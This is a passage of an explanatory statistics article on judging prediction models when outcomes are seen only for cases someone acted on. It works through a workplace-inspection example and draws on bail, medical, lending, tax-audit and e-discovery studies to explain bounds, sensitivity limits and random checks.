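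The researchers found that doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these patients gained nothing from it. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. The doctors may have known that some of these patients were too frail for treatment, so this alone would not prove a mistake. The researchers therefore compared similar patients who arrived on different shifts. On average, patients did no better on shifts when doctors tested more, but those with the highest predicted risk did do better, and fewer of them died.

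The hospital study uses chance differently from the bail study. Hospitals record deaths whether or not the patient was tested, and a test can lead to treatment that prevents the death. The comparison between shifts therefore measures how much testing helps at each level of risk, which a hospital needs to know before it lets a model choose which patients to test. The comparison could overstate the benefit, because shifts that test more may also be less crowded or have more experienced staff, and either could save lives without extra tests.

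### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Contraction compares a model with judges who work without it. The problem is different in courts that already use a model, because judges see its recommendation and may reject it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges often reject the recommendation. They asked whether each judge's decisions led to less misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate.

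The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, so its misconduct rate can't be fully observed. The researchers estimated it by extrapolating from judges who released different shares of similar defendants. For a given cutoff, the algorithm would release everyone with a risk score at or below it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one judge releases 70% of these people and 12% of those released offend, a second releases 80% and 13% offend, and a third releases 90% and 14% offend. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. If people at or below the cutoff make up three-quarters of all defendants, that 15% should be compared with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases three-quarters of her caseload. Repeating the calculation with other cutoffs gives estimates to compare with judges who have other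 release rates.

The judges did worse than the algorithm on average. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level. Nine judges in ten would have seen less misconduct if they had followed the algorithm, while the remaining tenth beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random.

Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they used curves instead of straight lines. They also tried extending the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge and putting limits on the rest. The finding therefore does not seem to depend much on how they extended the pattern.

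More and less skilled judges used the recorded information in much the same way, so they must differ in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The additional jailing had no detectable effect on misconduct.

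The study shows that judges differ a good deal in skill, which is a problem for any method that assumes they are equally good at reading defendants. But the skilled judges were spread evenly over the range of release rates. That is reassuring for the use of contraction in the New York comparison, which requires lenient and strict judges to be equally skilled as groups but allows for differences between individuals. The two studies cover different cities, though, so the pattern may not hold in New York.

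Comparing judges can improve training as well as scoring. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the assignment of judges in New York to correct a model's predictions for the missing outcomes, and the corrected model was more accurate.

### Two officers at the regulator

Suppose a computer assigns each of the regulator's 1,000 reports at random to one of two officers. Officer A orders many more inspections than Officer B. Together they account for the 200 inspections and 60 violations in the records.

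| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 500 | 500 |
| Sites inspected | 140 | 60 |
| Violations found | 38 | 22 |
| Reports on the new model's list | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, sites inspected | 80 | 40 |
| Violations found at those sites | 29 | 19 |

To apply contraction, the analysts take A's 140 inspected sites and keep the 60 that the model scores highest. If inspectors found violations at 25 of them, A and the model together did better than B, who found 22 with the same number of inspections. A difference of three could easily be luck, so the regulator would need many months of records, whereas New York had hundreds of thousands of cases.

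The analysts can also use the model to cut A's 140 sites to 100, which matches the regulator's overall rate of one inspection for every five reports. If those 100 sites contain 32 violations, the regulator would find 64 a month, four more than it finds now, by having officers like A draw up a long shortlist and using the model to shorten it. The estimate uses only known outcomes.

V matters again if the model chooses all 200 sites, and comparing the officers helps to estimate it. The computer assigned reports at random, so the 100 listed reports that went to A should contain about as many violations as the 100 that went to B. A had 40 more of these sites inspected than B, and inspectors found ten more violations, a rate of 25% for the extra inspections.

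Chen and colleagues give a formula that turns this kind of comparison into an estimate for all cases with features X. If Z stands for the officer,

P(Y* = 1 | X) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

The product D × Y is 1 if an inspector visited and found a violation, and 0 otherwise. Cov means covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. With two officers, the formula reduces to the difference in violations found divided by the difference in sites inspected. For the reports on the model's list, treated as a single group, that is

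(0.29 − 0.19) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.25.

If the violation rate were 25%, each group of 100 reports would contain 25 violations, but inspectors have already found 29 in A's group, with 20 sites still to visit. The formula fails here because it requires the officer's effect on a report's chance of inspection to be unrelated to the report's chance of a violation. Officers tend to agree about the most alarming reports and differ over the doubtful ones, so the sites that only A would inspect have a lower violation rate than the list as a whole. Chen and colleagues consider the requirement too strong for most uses and derive bounds for cases where it is not met.

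The analysts might instead estimate how many violations remain at the 20 listed sites that A left alone. If the rate there is also 25%, those sites have 5 violations, which makes 34 in each group of 100 and 68 on the whole list. Inspectors have already found 48 of these, so V is 20. But the hit rate seems to fall as officers move down the list. It was 47.5% for B's 40 inspections and 36.25% for A's 80. If the analysts extend that line to 100 inspections, much as Angelova and colleagues do, the rate is about 30.6%, or 61 violations on the whole list. V is then 13, barely more than the 12 violations that the regulator would give up.

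Both calculations assume that A and B rank cases the same way and that A works further down the ranking. *Multi Margin Selection in Leniency Designs*, however, argues that decision-makers who weigh information differently cannot be placed on a single scale from strict to lenient. Two of them may act equally often but on different kinds of case. If A prioritises sites where the caller sounded frightened and B prioritises those with old machinery, A's extra inspections are weak evidence about the 20 sites that A passed over. Those sites might contain no violations, in which case the list would have 29 in each half, or 58 in total. V would then be 10, and the new model would find two fewer violations than the staff.

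## Bounds on the true improvement

The analysts have estimated V, the number of violations among the 80 newly chosen reports, as 21, 20, 13, 11 and 10, each time using a different assumption about the sites nobody visited. The new model beats current practice under the first three estimates and loses to it under the last two. The analysts can avoid choosing one estimate by working out every value of V that fits the records and then seeing how far reasonable assumptions narrow the range.

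### What the records alone allow

The violations on the shared reports count for both lists and cancel, and the 720 reports on neither list never enter the comparison. If W is the number of violations among the dropped cases, then

improvement = V − W.

Both lists have room for 200 reports, so the model must drop one report for each one it adds. If it swaps k reports, then

improvement = k × (rate among newly chosen cases − rate among dropped cases).

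Here k is 80 and W is 12, so the model is an improvement if more than 15% of the newly chosen sites are breaking the rules. The comparison is fair only at equal capacity, since a list of 220 reports could contain more violations just by being longer.

V is between 0 and 80, so the improvement is between −12 and +68 violations a month, and the new model's hit rate is between 24% and 64%, against 30% for the staff. Every value in that range fits the records equally well. The fact that the range extends much further above zero than below it is not evidence in the model's favour, because a lottery that replaced the 80 dropped reports with 80 drawn at random from the uninspected ones would have the same range.

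Economists call these worst-case bounds, and call a quantity partially identified if the data are compatible with more than one value of it. Charles Manski developed such bounds for selectively recorded outcomes in 1989 and for the effects of treatments in 1990. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used the same idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative.

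For some measures, the range is much narrower if the analysts compare the two lists directly instead of bounding each one separately. Recall, for example, is the share of all violations in the queue that inspectors find. Current practice finds 60, and the 800 uninspected sites could hold between 0 and 800 more, so its recall is between 7% and 100%. The new model's recall, bounded the same way, is between 6% and 91%. Subtracting one range from the other gives a change of −94 to +84 percentage points, but those extremes are impossible because they require the same uninspected sites to be full of violations in one calculation and free of them in the other. If the analysts assume the same violations for both lists, the change lies between −20 and +49 points.

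Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that a direct comparison brings no benefit for the hit rate, which depends only on the cases a list includes. In one application, they used about 48,000 synthetic records based on a real programme for high-risk patients to test whether an algorithm alone would do better than doctors who had its advice, judging by how many of the patients left out did not need the programme. With the same limit on the effect of unrecorded information, the direct comparison found that the algorithm alone did worse in every patient group except white patients under 65, while subtracting separate ranges could establish this only for patients aged 65 and over.

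### Why more records do not narrow the range

Suppose the regulator collects a full year of records and every month looks like the first. The model swaps 960 reports, and inspectors have found 144 violations among the dropped ones. The improvement lies between −144 and +816 violations in 2,400 inspections, so the hit rate changes by between −6 and +34 percentage points, the same range as after one month. The width of the range is always the number of swaps divided by the number of inspections, here 80/200, or 40 points. A model that swapped only 20 reports a month would have a range 10 points wide.

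The extra records do reduce sampling error. Inspectors found violations at 15% of 80 dropped sites, and with a sample that small the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 23%. After 960 visits, the range would narrow to about 13% to 17%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates this imprecision from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. He thinks identification problems are often the bigger difficulty.

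In a simulation, Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, calculated ranges for a model's average error on the quarter of cases it predicted worst, where errors ran from 0 to 1. Including a cautious allowance for chance, the range was 0.614 wide with 1,000 records and 0.147 wide with 100,000. Missing outcomes accounted for 0.095 of the width in both cases, so even unlimited records would not have reduced it below that.

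### Limits on how far the unseen cases can differ

Hardly anyone would believe that all 80 newly chosen sites are breaking the rules, or that none of them are. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a way to use such judgements. They define a confounding function, which is the rate of the problem among cases left alone minus the rate among acted-on cases with the same recorded features:

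δ(X) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0) − P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1).

The observed violation rates were 30% for factories and 20% for warehouses. If the rate at uninspected factories is really 10%, then δ is −0.20 for factories. For the 50 factories and 30 warehouses among the newly chosen reports,

V = 50 × (0.30 + δ for factories) + 30 × (0.20 + δ for warehouses).

If δ is zero for both factories and warehouses, ignorability holds and V is 21. With no restriction, δ can be anything from −0.30 to +0.70 for factories and from −0.20 to +0.80 for warehouses, because a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. V then runs from 0 to 80, the worst-case range again. Between these extremes, the analysts can choose a lowest and a highest value of δ for each kind of site.

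The simplest limit is a multiple of the observed rate. For example, the analysts might assume that the violation rate at uninspected factories and warehouses is between half and twice the rate at inspected ones.

| Rate at uninspected sites, relative to similar inspected sites | V | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 21 | +9 |
| Two-thirds to one and a half times | 14 to 31.5 | +2 to +19.5 |
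| Half to twice | 10.5 to 42 | −1.5 to +30 |
| No restriction | 0 to 80 | −12 to +68 |

Kleinberg and colleagues used a multiple of this kind to test how wrong their bail results could be, and lenders often scale up the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate for rejected ones. Mansouri instead limits the odds, which are the chance of a problem divided by the chance of no problem. This has the advantage that no multiple can push a rate above 100%. If the odds at uninspected sites are between half and twice those at similar inspected sites, the factory rate lies between 17.6% and 46.2%, the warehouse rate between 11.1% and 33.3%, and V between about 12.2 and 33.1. The model then wins, at least narrowly, but it could lose if the analysts applied "half to twice" to the rates. Analysts should therefore state whether a limit applies to rates or to odds.

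A proxy outcome recorded for every site can also set the limits. Suppose the analysts look up whether each site reported an injury in the month before the inspections. At 75% of the inspected sites similar to the newly chosen ones, the injury record matched the inspection result, meaning that the site had both an injury and a violation or had neither. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy matches the truth equally often among cases nobody acted on. The injury record would then differ from the true outcome at 20 of the 80 newly chosen sites.

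Suppose only 4 of the 80 sites reported an injury. At most 4 of the 20 misleading records can be injuries without a violation, so at least 16 must be violations without an injury. V is largest when all 20 are violations without an injury and the 4 sites with injuries also have violations, for a total of 24. V therefore lies between 16 and 24, and the model performs better throughout that range.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 75%. Staff may be good at spotting dangerous sites that have not yet had an injury. If they have already sent inspectors to most of those sites, the injury record will be misleading less often at the sites they left alone. With 8 misleading records instead of 20, V would lie between 4 and 12, and the model could at best tie.

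Random assignment to decision-makers gives bounds that don't require a proxy. Inspectors followed up 80 of the 100 listed reports that went to Officer A and found 29 violations, so that group contains between 29 and 49 violations. They followed up 40 of Officer B's 100 and found 19, so that group contains between 19 and 79. Because assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of violations, and only 29 to 49 is possible for both. The whole list therefore contains between 58 and 98 violations, and V is between 10 and 50.

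The earlier estimates of 20 and 13 depended on both officers ranking cases the same way, but these limits do not. The improvement could be anything from −2 to +38, so either list could be better, but the largest possible loss falls from 12 violations to 2. With only 100 reports in each group, chance differences between the groups could move these limits by several violations, so the regulator would want more than one month of records.

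### How wrong the estimate would have to be

An analyst who does not want to defend a particular limit can instead calculate the breakdown value, the smallest departure from ignorability that would overturn the conclusion. Based on the records of similar inspected sites, the newly chosen reports should yield 21 violations, and the model has an advantage only if they yield more than 12. The advantage therefore disappears if the true violation rate at these sites is only 12/21, or 57%, of the rate at similar inspected sites. At that point, the odds of a violation at the uninspected sites are about half those at the inspected ones.

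The 57% is an average over the 80 sites. If staff had private information about factories but not about warehouses, the 30 warehouses would still contain 6 violations, and the model would lose its advantage only if the factory rate fell from 30% to 12%. That is a much bigger drop, to 40% of the observed rate rather than 57%, but the rate in the earlier example of the frightened callers was even lower, at 10%.

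The officers who passed over the 80 reports can best say whether they had good reasons. The analysts could show them a sample and ask why they left each site alone. An answer such as "a colleague was there last week" points to information that could make a site much safer than it looks on file, whereas "we ran out of inspectors" does not. But the officers may want to defend their decisions, and the analysts their model, so both should give their views before anyone calculates the breakdown value.

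Mansouri explains how to convert such opinions into a limit. If the observed rate is 10% and experts believe the hidden rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the odds could differ by a factor of up to 2.25. For the regulator, that would be just enough to reverse the result. Inspecting a random sample of the uninspected cases would provide better evidence than opinions.

The inspection results also suggest that the staff can tell good reports from bad ones, even among those the model ranks highly. On the new model's list, the 40 extra sites that Officer A had inspected produced violations at only 53% of the rate at the 40 that Officer B selected, though some of this drop may come from differences that are on file, such as the type of site. A ratio of 57% is therefore plausible. The comparison between officers also showed that V is at least 10, which is 48% of 21. If that limit holds, the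 model is worse only if the ratio lies between 48% and 57%, and then it finds at most two fewer violations a month.

Chance makes the result less secure than the breakdown value of 57% suggests. The figure of 21 is based on visits to only 50 factories and 10 warehouses, so its 95% margin of error is about 10 violations either way. At the low end, V would be 11 and the model would be worse even if ignorability held. With a year of data at the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 3 violations a month. At the low end of that range, 18 violations, the model would be worse only if the uninspected sites had less than about 66% of the observed rate.

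### Personal loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 applications for personal loans made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The typical loan was for 10,000 Australian dollars. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. The outcomes of the other applications are unknown because either the bank refused the application or the applicant declined the offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere that the bank's data would not show.

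The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features, and that their default rate was at most some multiple of the borrowers' rate. The lower limit is open to question, since people who decline an offer because another lender charges less may be safer than those who accept it.

They used this assumption first to build new credit scores, which rank applicants by the highest default risk that the limits allow. The highest risk for applicants with features X is

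highest risk = observed default rate × [1 + share without a loan × (multiple − 1)].

Suppose a bank lent to 80% of applicants in one group and 10% in another, and 2% of borrowers in each group defaulted. If applicants without loans could be up to twice as likely to default, the default rate across all applicants could be as high as 2.4% in the first group and 3.8% in the second. A score trained only on borrowers would treat the groups as equal, while the new score would penalise the second group because the bank knows less about it.

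If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the new one, which allowed for twice the default rate, would change its decision on 10.1% of all applications. Using the new score is cautious, but it would make loans harder to get for applicants from groups that seldom received them in the past, and the bank would then learn even less about those groups.

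The researchers then asked whether an ordinary score, trained on borrowers, was less accurate for people with low incomes. They measured its mean squared error (the Brier score) for applicants below and above the median income. Under ignorability, the error was 0.169 for the lower-income group, 24% higher than the 0.136 for the higher-income group. As the researchers raised the multiple, the range for each group widened, and the two ranges began to overlap at 1.69. Anyone who doubts that the difference exists would therefore have to believe that applicants without loans could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

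The Spanish loans studied by Kozodoi and colleagues give a rough idea of whether that is plausible. People who received them at random were, by coincidence, also 1.69 times as likely to default as those accepted in the normal way. But this ratio compares people with different recorded features, which presumably explain much of the gap. It also compares all applicants with accepted ones, so the ratio for rejected applicants would be higher. The loans and countries differ too, so the comparison shows only that a ratio of this size is possible in lending.

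Under ignorability, the AUROC was slightly higher for the lower-income group (0.616) than for the higher-income group (0.603), and the two ranges overlapped almost completely when the multiple was only 1.25. A bank that reported only the AUROC would therefore not find the fairly robust disadvantage for poorer applicants that appears in the mean squared error.

### Fairer algorithms and medical models

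Courts and regulators sometimes need to know whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is as accurate but treats groups more equally. American employment law, for example, can forbid a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that it is sometimes possible to prove such an alternative exists despite selective labels, even with no assumption about how people decided which outcomes to reveal. An organisation therefore cannot always defend its algorithm by arguing that selective labels make accuracy too hard to measure.

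They judge an algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the shares of each group that it selects. An algorithm is on the accuracy and fairness frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Only the error rates require outcomes, so the researchers fill in each missing outcome with the existing algorithm's decision, recording a problem if it would have acted and no problem if it would not.

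This assumption favours the existing algorithm as much as possible, because under it the algorithm is right about every case without a recorded outcome. If a rival algorithm makes fewer errors under this assumption, its advantage will be at least as large under any other. If the existing algorithm is not on the frontier here, the researchers can construct a single replacement that reduces errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection, whatever the missing outcomes are.

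Changing the decision for one kind of case is guaranteed to reduce errors only if more than half of all cases of that kind have a recorded outcome that contradicts the old decision. Suppose an old algorithm selects all 100 reports about bakeries. Inspectors visit 70 of the bakeries and find violations at 10 and none at the other 60. A new algorithm that selects no bakeries avoids at least 60 unnecessary inspections and misses at most 40 violations, the 10 on record and perhaps all 30 at the unvisited bakeries, so it makes at least 20 fewer errors.

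An organisation that acts on few cases will find that condition hard to meet. The workplace regulator inspects one site in five, so it could give such a guarantee only for kinds of site that inspectors visit unusually often. The method also treats an unnecessary inspection and a missed violation as equally bad. Liu, Molinari and Velez are still preparing applications to real data, so we don't yet know how often the test would detect an inferior algorithm in practice.

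Hospitals face a related problem when a model's training data come from patients who differ from those it will serve. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate how large a model's average error could be in a wider population. They assume that a patient's chance of being in the hospital's data depends only on certain variables the hospital has recorded, such as income, education and disability. For the wider population, they need full data on only some of these variables, plus the mean and variance of the others.

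Suppose that income is known for the wider population but individual records of disability are not. The method first weights the hospital's patients to match the population's incomes. Then, for each combination of medical features and outcome, it compares how common the combination is among disabled and non-disabled patients with the same income, and uses the higher rate. For example, if a combination describes 4% of disabled patients and 2% of the others, or 2.5% of all patients with that income, the method counts it as if it described 4%, so each patient it describes gets a weight of 4/2.5 = 1.6. The resulting average error is an upper bound, because some patients are counted too often but none are counted too little.

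The researchers tested this on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, by simulating hospital data that overrepresented some kinds of patient. The calculated bound was at or above the true error in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the best standard weighting method. It was also tight enough to be informative, at no more than 0.17 above the true error in 95% of the tests. Error was measured in log loss, on which predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The researchers also compared records from a Boston hospital with the All of Us participants, and the bound was close to the true error for models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.

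In theory, a valid upper bound is never too low, so the 3% of failures come from breaches of the assumptions or from small samples. A more important limitation for selective labels is that the method can correct only for influences the hospital recorded, such as a disability in the patient's file, and not for a doctor's unwritten impression. The limits on δ do allow for such impressions if the analyst sets them wide enough.

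### When the range includes zero

Cochran's complaint is still the usual objection to bounds: they include zero so often that they may not show which option an organisation should choose. Liu, Wang and Altman add that analysts tend to choose the limits ad hoc. Manski argues that exact figures are often worse, because they depend on assumptions few people would accept if they saw them stated. He calls the result "incredible certitude". Telling the regulator that the model would find exactly nine more violations would be an example. Manski blames incentives that reward researchers for strong findings and simple recommendations.

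Even wide bounds can also show which of two models is better. Mansouri took American loans whose repayment was known and hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that made the odds of default differ by a factor of up to three between hidden and visible loans. He did this 20 times and each time compared three models in pairs on their average error over the worst-predicted 5% of loans, for 60 comparisons in total. With bounds that allowed for a factor of up to three, the two models' ranges did not overlap in 37 comparisons, and the ranking was correct in all 37. The other 23 were undecided. Under ignorability, the same method ranked every pair, both in these comparisons and in 60 more that used the worst-predicted 10% of loans, but 16 of the 120 rankings were wrong.

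Mansouri knew the correct limit because he had hidden the outcomes himself. When he set the limit below two, the ranges never contained the true error, before any allowance for chance. Bounds are only as trustworthy as the limit used to calculate them, and an analyst who chooses a narrow limit to get a clear answer is again relying on a strong assumption.

If the range still includes zero, an organisation has to decide how much risk to take. One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The regulator would then keep its current list, which is known to contain 60 violations, because the new one might contain only 48. Another rule, minimax regret, also accounts for missed opportunities. Regret is the difference between what the regulator achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known V in advance.

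Suppose the regulator makes a share f of the 80 swaps, chosen at random. If V is 0, it loses 12 × f violations compared with making no swaps. If V is 80, it misses 68 × (1 − f) violations compared with making them all. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at f = 0.85. The regulator would then make 68 of the 80 swaps, and its regret could not exceed 10.2 violations. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows that, in general, this rule adopts one option entirely only if it is better for every possible set of missing outcomes, and otherwise divides cases between the two.

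The figure of 68 swaps comes from allowing for the possibility that all 80 sites are in violation, which nobody believes. If the regulator uses the range of 10 to 50 violations from the comparison between officers, the same rule gives 76 swaps, with a regret of at most 1.9 violations. The worst-case rule still gives none, since the new list might contain two fewer violations. The two rules give different answers because they weigh a possible loss against a missed gain differently, and which matters more can't be determined from the inspection records.

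The regulator can also reduce the risk by making fewer swaps and choosing them carefully. Suppose that 30 of the 80 dropped reports concern small offices, where inspectors found only one violation in total. If the regulator stopped inspecting those offices and visited the 30 highest-ranked newly chosen sites instead, it would find at most one fewer violation a month and could find up to 29 more.

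## Random checks of the cases left alone

Every estimate and range for V so far is based on sites that somebody chose to inspect. The regulator can also send inspectors to a random sample of the 80 newly chosen sites. This is a random check, in which the organisation acts on a randomly chosen case that it would otherwise have left alone, to learn its outcome. Because the sample is random, the results also describe the sites that remain unvisited, and the analysts don't need to know why staff passed them over.

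### A chance that the analysts set themselves

Inverse probability weighting was unreliable because the analysts had to estimate p(X), the chance that staff would inspect a site, from files that left out some of the staff's reasons. For a random check, the analysts set the chance themselves and a computer draws the sites, so a site with a frightened caller is as likely to be drawn as any other. Random sampling makes ignorability hold, so the analysts don't have to assume it.

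Write π for a case's chance of a check, and let R be 1 if the computer draws the case and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

estimated V = sum over the newly chosen cases of (R / π) × Y*.

If the computer draws 20 of the 80 sites, π is 1/4 and each violation that inspectors find counts four times. If they find 5 violations at the 20 sites, the estimate is 20. A site with a violation has a one in four chance of being drawn and adding 4 to the total, so it adds 1 on average. A site without a violation adds 0. The estimate therefore equals V on average over all the samples the computer could have drawn, whatever the staff knew.

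The analysts can also keep their predictions and use the checks to correct them, with the same doubly robust formula as before. Suppose they predict a 40% violation rate at every newly chosen site, or 32 violations in total. That includes 8 at the 20 checked sites, where inspectors find only 5. Each checked site represents four newly chosen sites, so the error of −3 is multiplied by four and the estimate becomes 32 − 12 = 20. When the analysts had to estimate the chance of inspection, one of their two models had to be right. They now know that chance, so even poor predictions don't bias the estimate, though good ones make it more precise.

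Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested this estimator on a problem with the same structure. A language model judges whether AI agents have completed their tasks, and human experts can grade only some of the attempts. The usual shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, where the judge's errors depended on how an agent approached the task, the shortcut produced average errors of up to 24.5 percentage points in the agents' success rates and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. When experts graded a random sample of attempts, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

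### Twenty checks a month

Five violations in 20 checks is a rate of 25%, above the break-even rate of 15%. But with so few checks, the exact 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. It excludes only true rates that would make a result this high or this low very unlikely. Because the interval includes rates below 15%, the new model could still be worse than the staff.

If the regulator makes 20 such checks a month for six months and finds 30 violations in 120 checks, the rate is again 25%, but the interval narrows to roughly 18% to 34%, which is entirely above 15%.

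Both intervals assume that the checked sites are a sample from a continuing stream of reports, which suits a regulator deciding which list to use in future. If the regulator is interested only in one month's 80 sites, the range is a little narrower, because inspectors have already checked a quarter of them. With five violations in the 20 checked sites, the range for V is then 9 to 36.

The 15% is also an estimate. Suppose the regulator makes room for the checks by skipping 20 of the 80 dropped cases each month, also chosen by lot. Over six months inspectors visit 360 dropped sites and, at the same rate, find 54 violations. The difference between 25% and 15% is ten percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 8.6 points either way. Across 80 swaps, the new model would find between about 1 and 15 more violations a month. The lower end of that range is much closer to zero than it would be if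 the 15% were treated as exact.

The regulator should decide on the six months in advance. If the analysts recalculate the interval every month and stop as soon as it excludes 15%, they are more likely to be misled by random variation. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the series. With a method designed for repeated checks, that figure rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider. This method also requires the true rate to stay the same, so it would not be valid if the regulator kept adjusting its model during the six months.

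### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs the best-documented programme of random checks. It ordinarily audits tax returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program audits a random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to improve the formulas used to choose returns for ordinary audits.

The IRS's instructions to staff, *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), describe a stratified sample in which the agency sorts returns into groups, draws at random within each group and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners must open an examination of every return in the sample, apart from a list of exclusions. Without that rule, an examiner could set aside returns that looked fine, and unrecorded judgement would again determine which outcomes the agency learns. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023) adds that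 audits with no adjustment are just as important as those with large ones, because the selection formulas need accurate returns to compare with inaccurate ones.

The programme's sample fell from 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The 2021 sample has two parts, which the IRS calls "explore" and "exploit" in its manual. For the explore part, the IRS uses models to group returns, partly by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error, and draws 1,500 at random from the groups, so that every return has some chance of selection. For the exploit part, it selects 2,500 of the remaining returns on which a lot more tax seems likely to be due. Auditing those 2,500 may bring in more money, but the results alone can't show how common errors are among other taxpayers.

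Smaller samples also make estimates for particular groups less precise. The old design included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The new one has included fewer than 500, which makes the margin of error more than twice as wide.

Random selection also does not help an examiner find hidden income. IRS examiners differ in how much they detect, and the agency estimates what its best examiners would have found on every return. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated annual tax losses from under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO notes that the adjusted figure could be too low if some kinds of evasion escape every examiner, or too high if some examiners see errors that are not there.

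Random audits are also an expensive way to collect tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure under-reporting. They treated the random audits of 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and tested several rules for picking 600 returns a year. One rule, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bands by predicted tax owed, draws more often from the higher bands, picks at random within a band and weights each result by one over its chance of selection. The last two columns below show the bias of the estimated average under-reporting and the estimate's standard deviation across repeated runs, both as percentages of the true value.

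| How the rule picks audits | Tax found | Audits with no change | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, 10% at random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The second and third rules used a model to predict the unaudited returns, so their estimates are biased but steady. Adaptive bin sampling found about as much tax, and its estimate had almost no bias. But that estimate varied so much that in a typical run it was about 31% from the truth, compared with about 19% for the estimate from auditing only the highest predictions. Henderson and colleagues still favour adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. An agency that audits only the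 highest predictions cannot measure the bias in its estimate, and auditing more returns in the same way may not reduce it.

### Discarded documents and unflagged payments

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, which lawyers call responsive documents. When there are hundreds of thousands of emails to search, lawyers use keywords or a model to choose which ones people will read, and nobody reads the rest. To test the search, they read a random sample of the unread emails. They call this an elusion test because it measures how many responsive documents eluded the search.

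The law firm Sidley describes one such test in a patent dispute, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. The discard pile contained the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. According to the decision, published on FindLaw, it held 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two more responsive documents.

Two in 2,397 is less than a tenth of 1%, which makes the search look thorough. But each sampled document stands for about 246, so the estimate for the whole pile is about 490 responsive documents, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,780. Ten days earlier, the company had produced 54. When a problem is rare and the pile of unexamined cases is enormous, a low rate in the sample can go with a large number of misses. As ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains, it also becomes burdensome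 to read enough documents for a useful estimate. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic evidence, and TAR is technology-assisted review.)

Some lawyers define the discard pile more narrowly, as the documents that no person was going to read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overstate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. One reason is that reviewers may have wrongly rejected some responsive documents, which a sample of unread documents would miss.

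The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois adopted a fuller procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.* (2018). According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the party mixes 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 500 that they marked non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody reviewed. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The workplace regulator could similarly avoid telling inspectors which visits are random checks, because an inspector who knows that staff had dismissed a site might look less hard.

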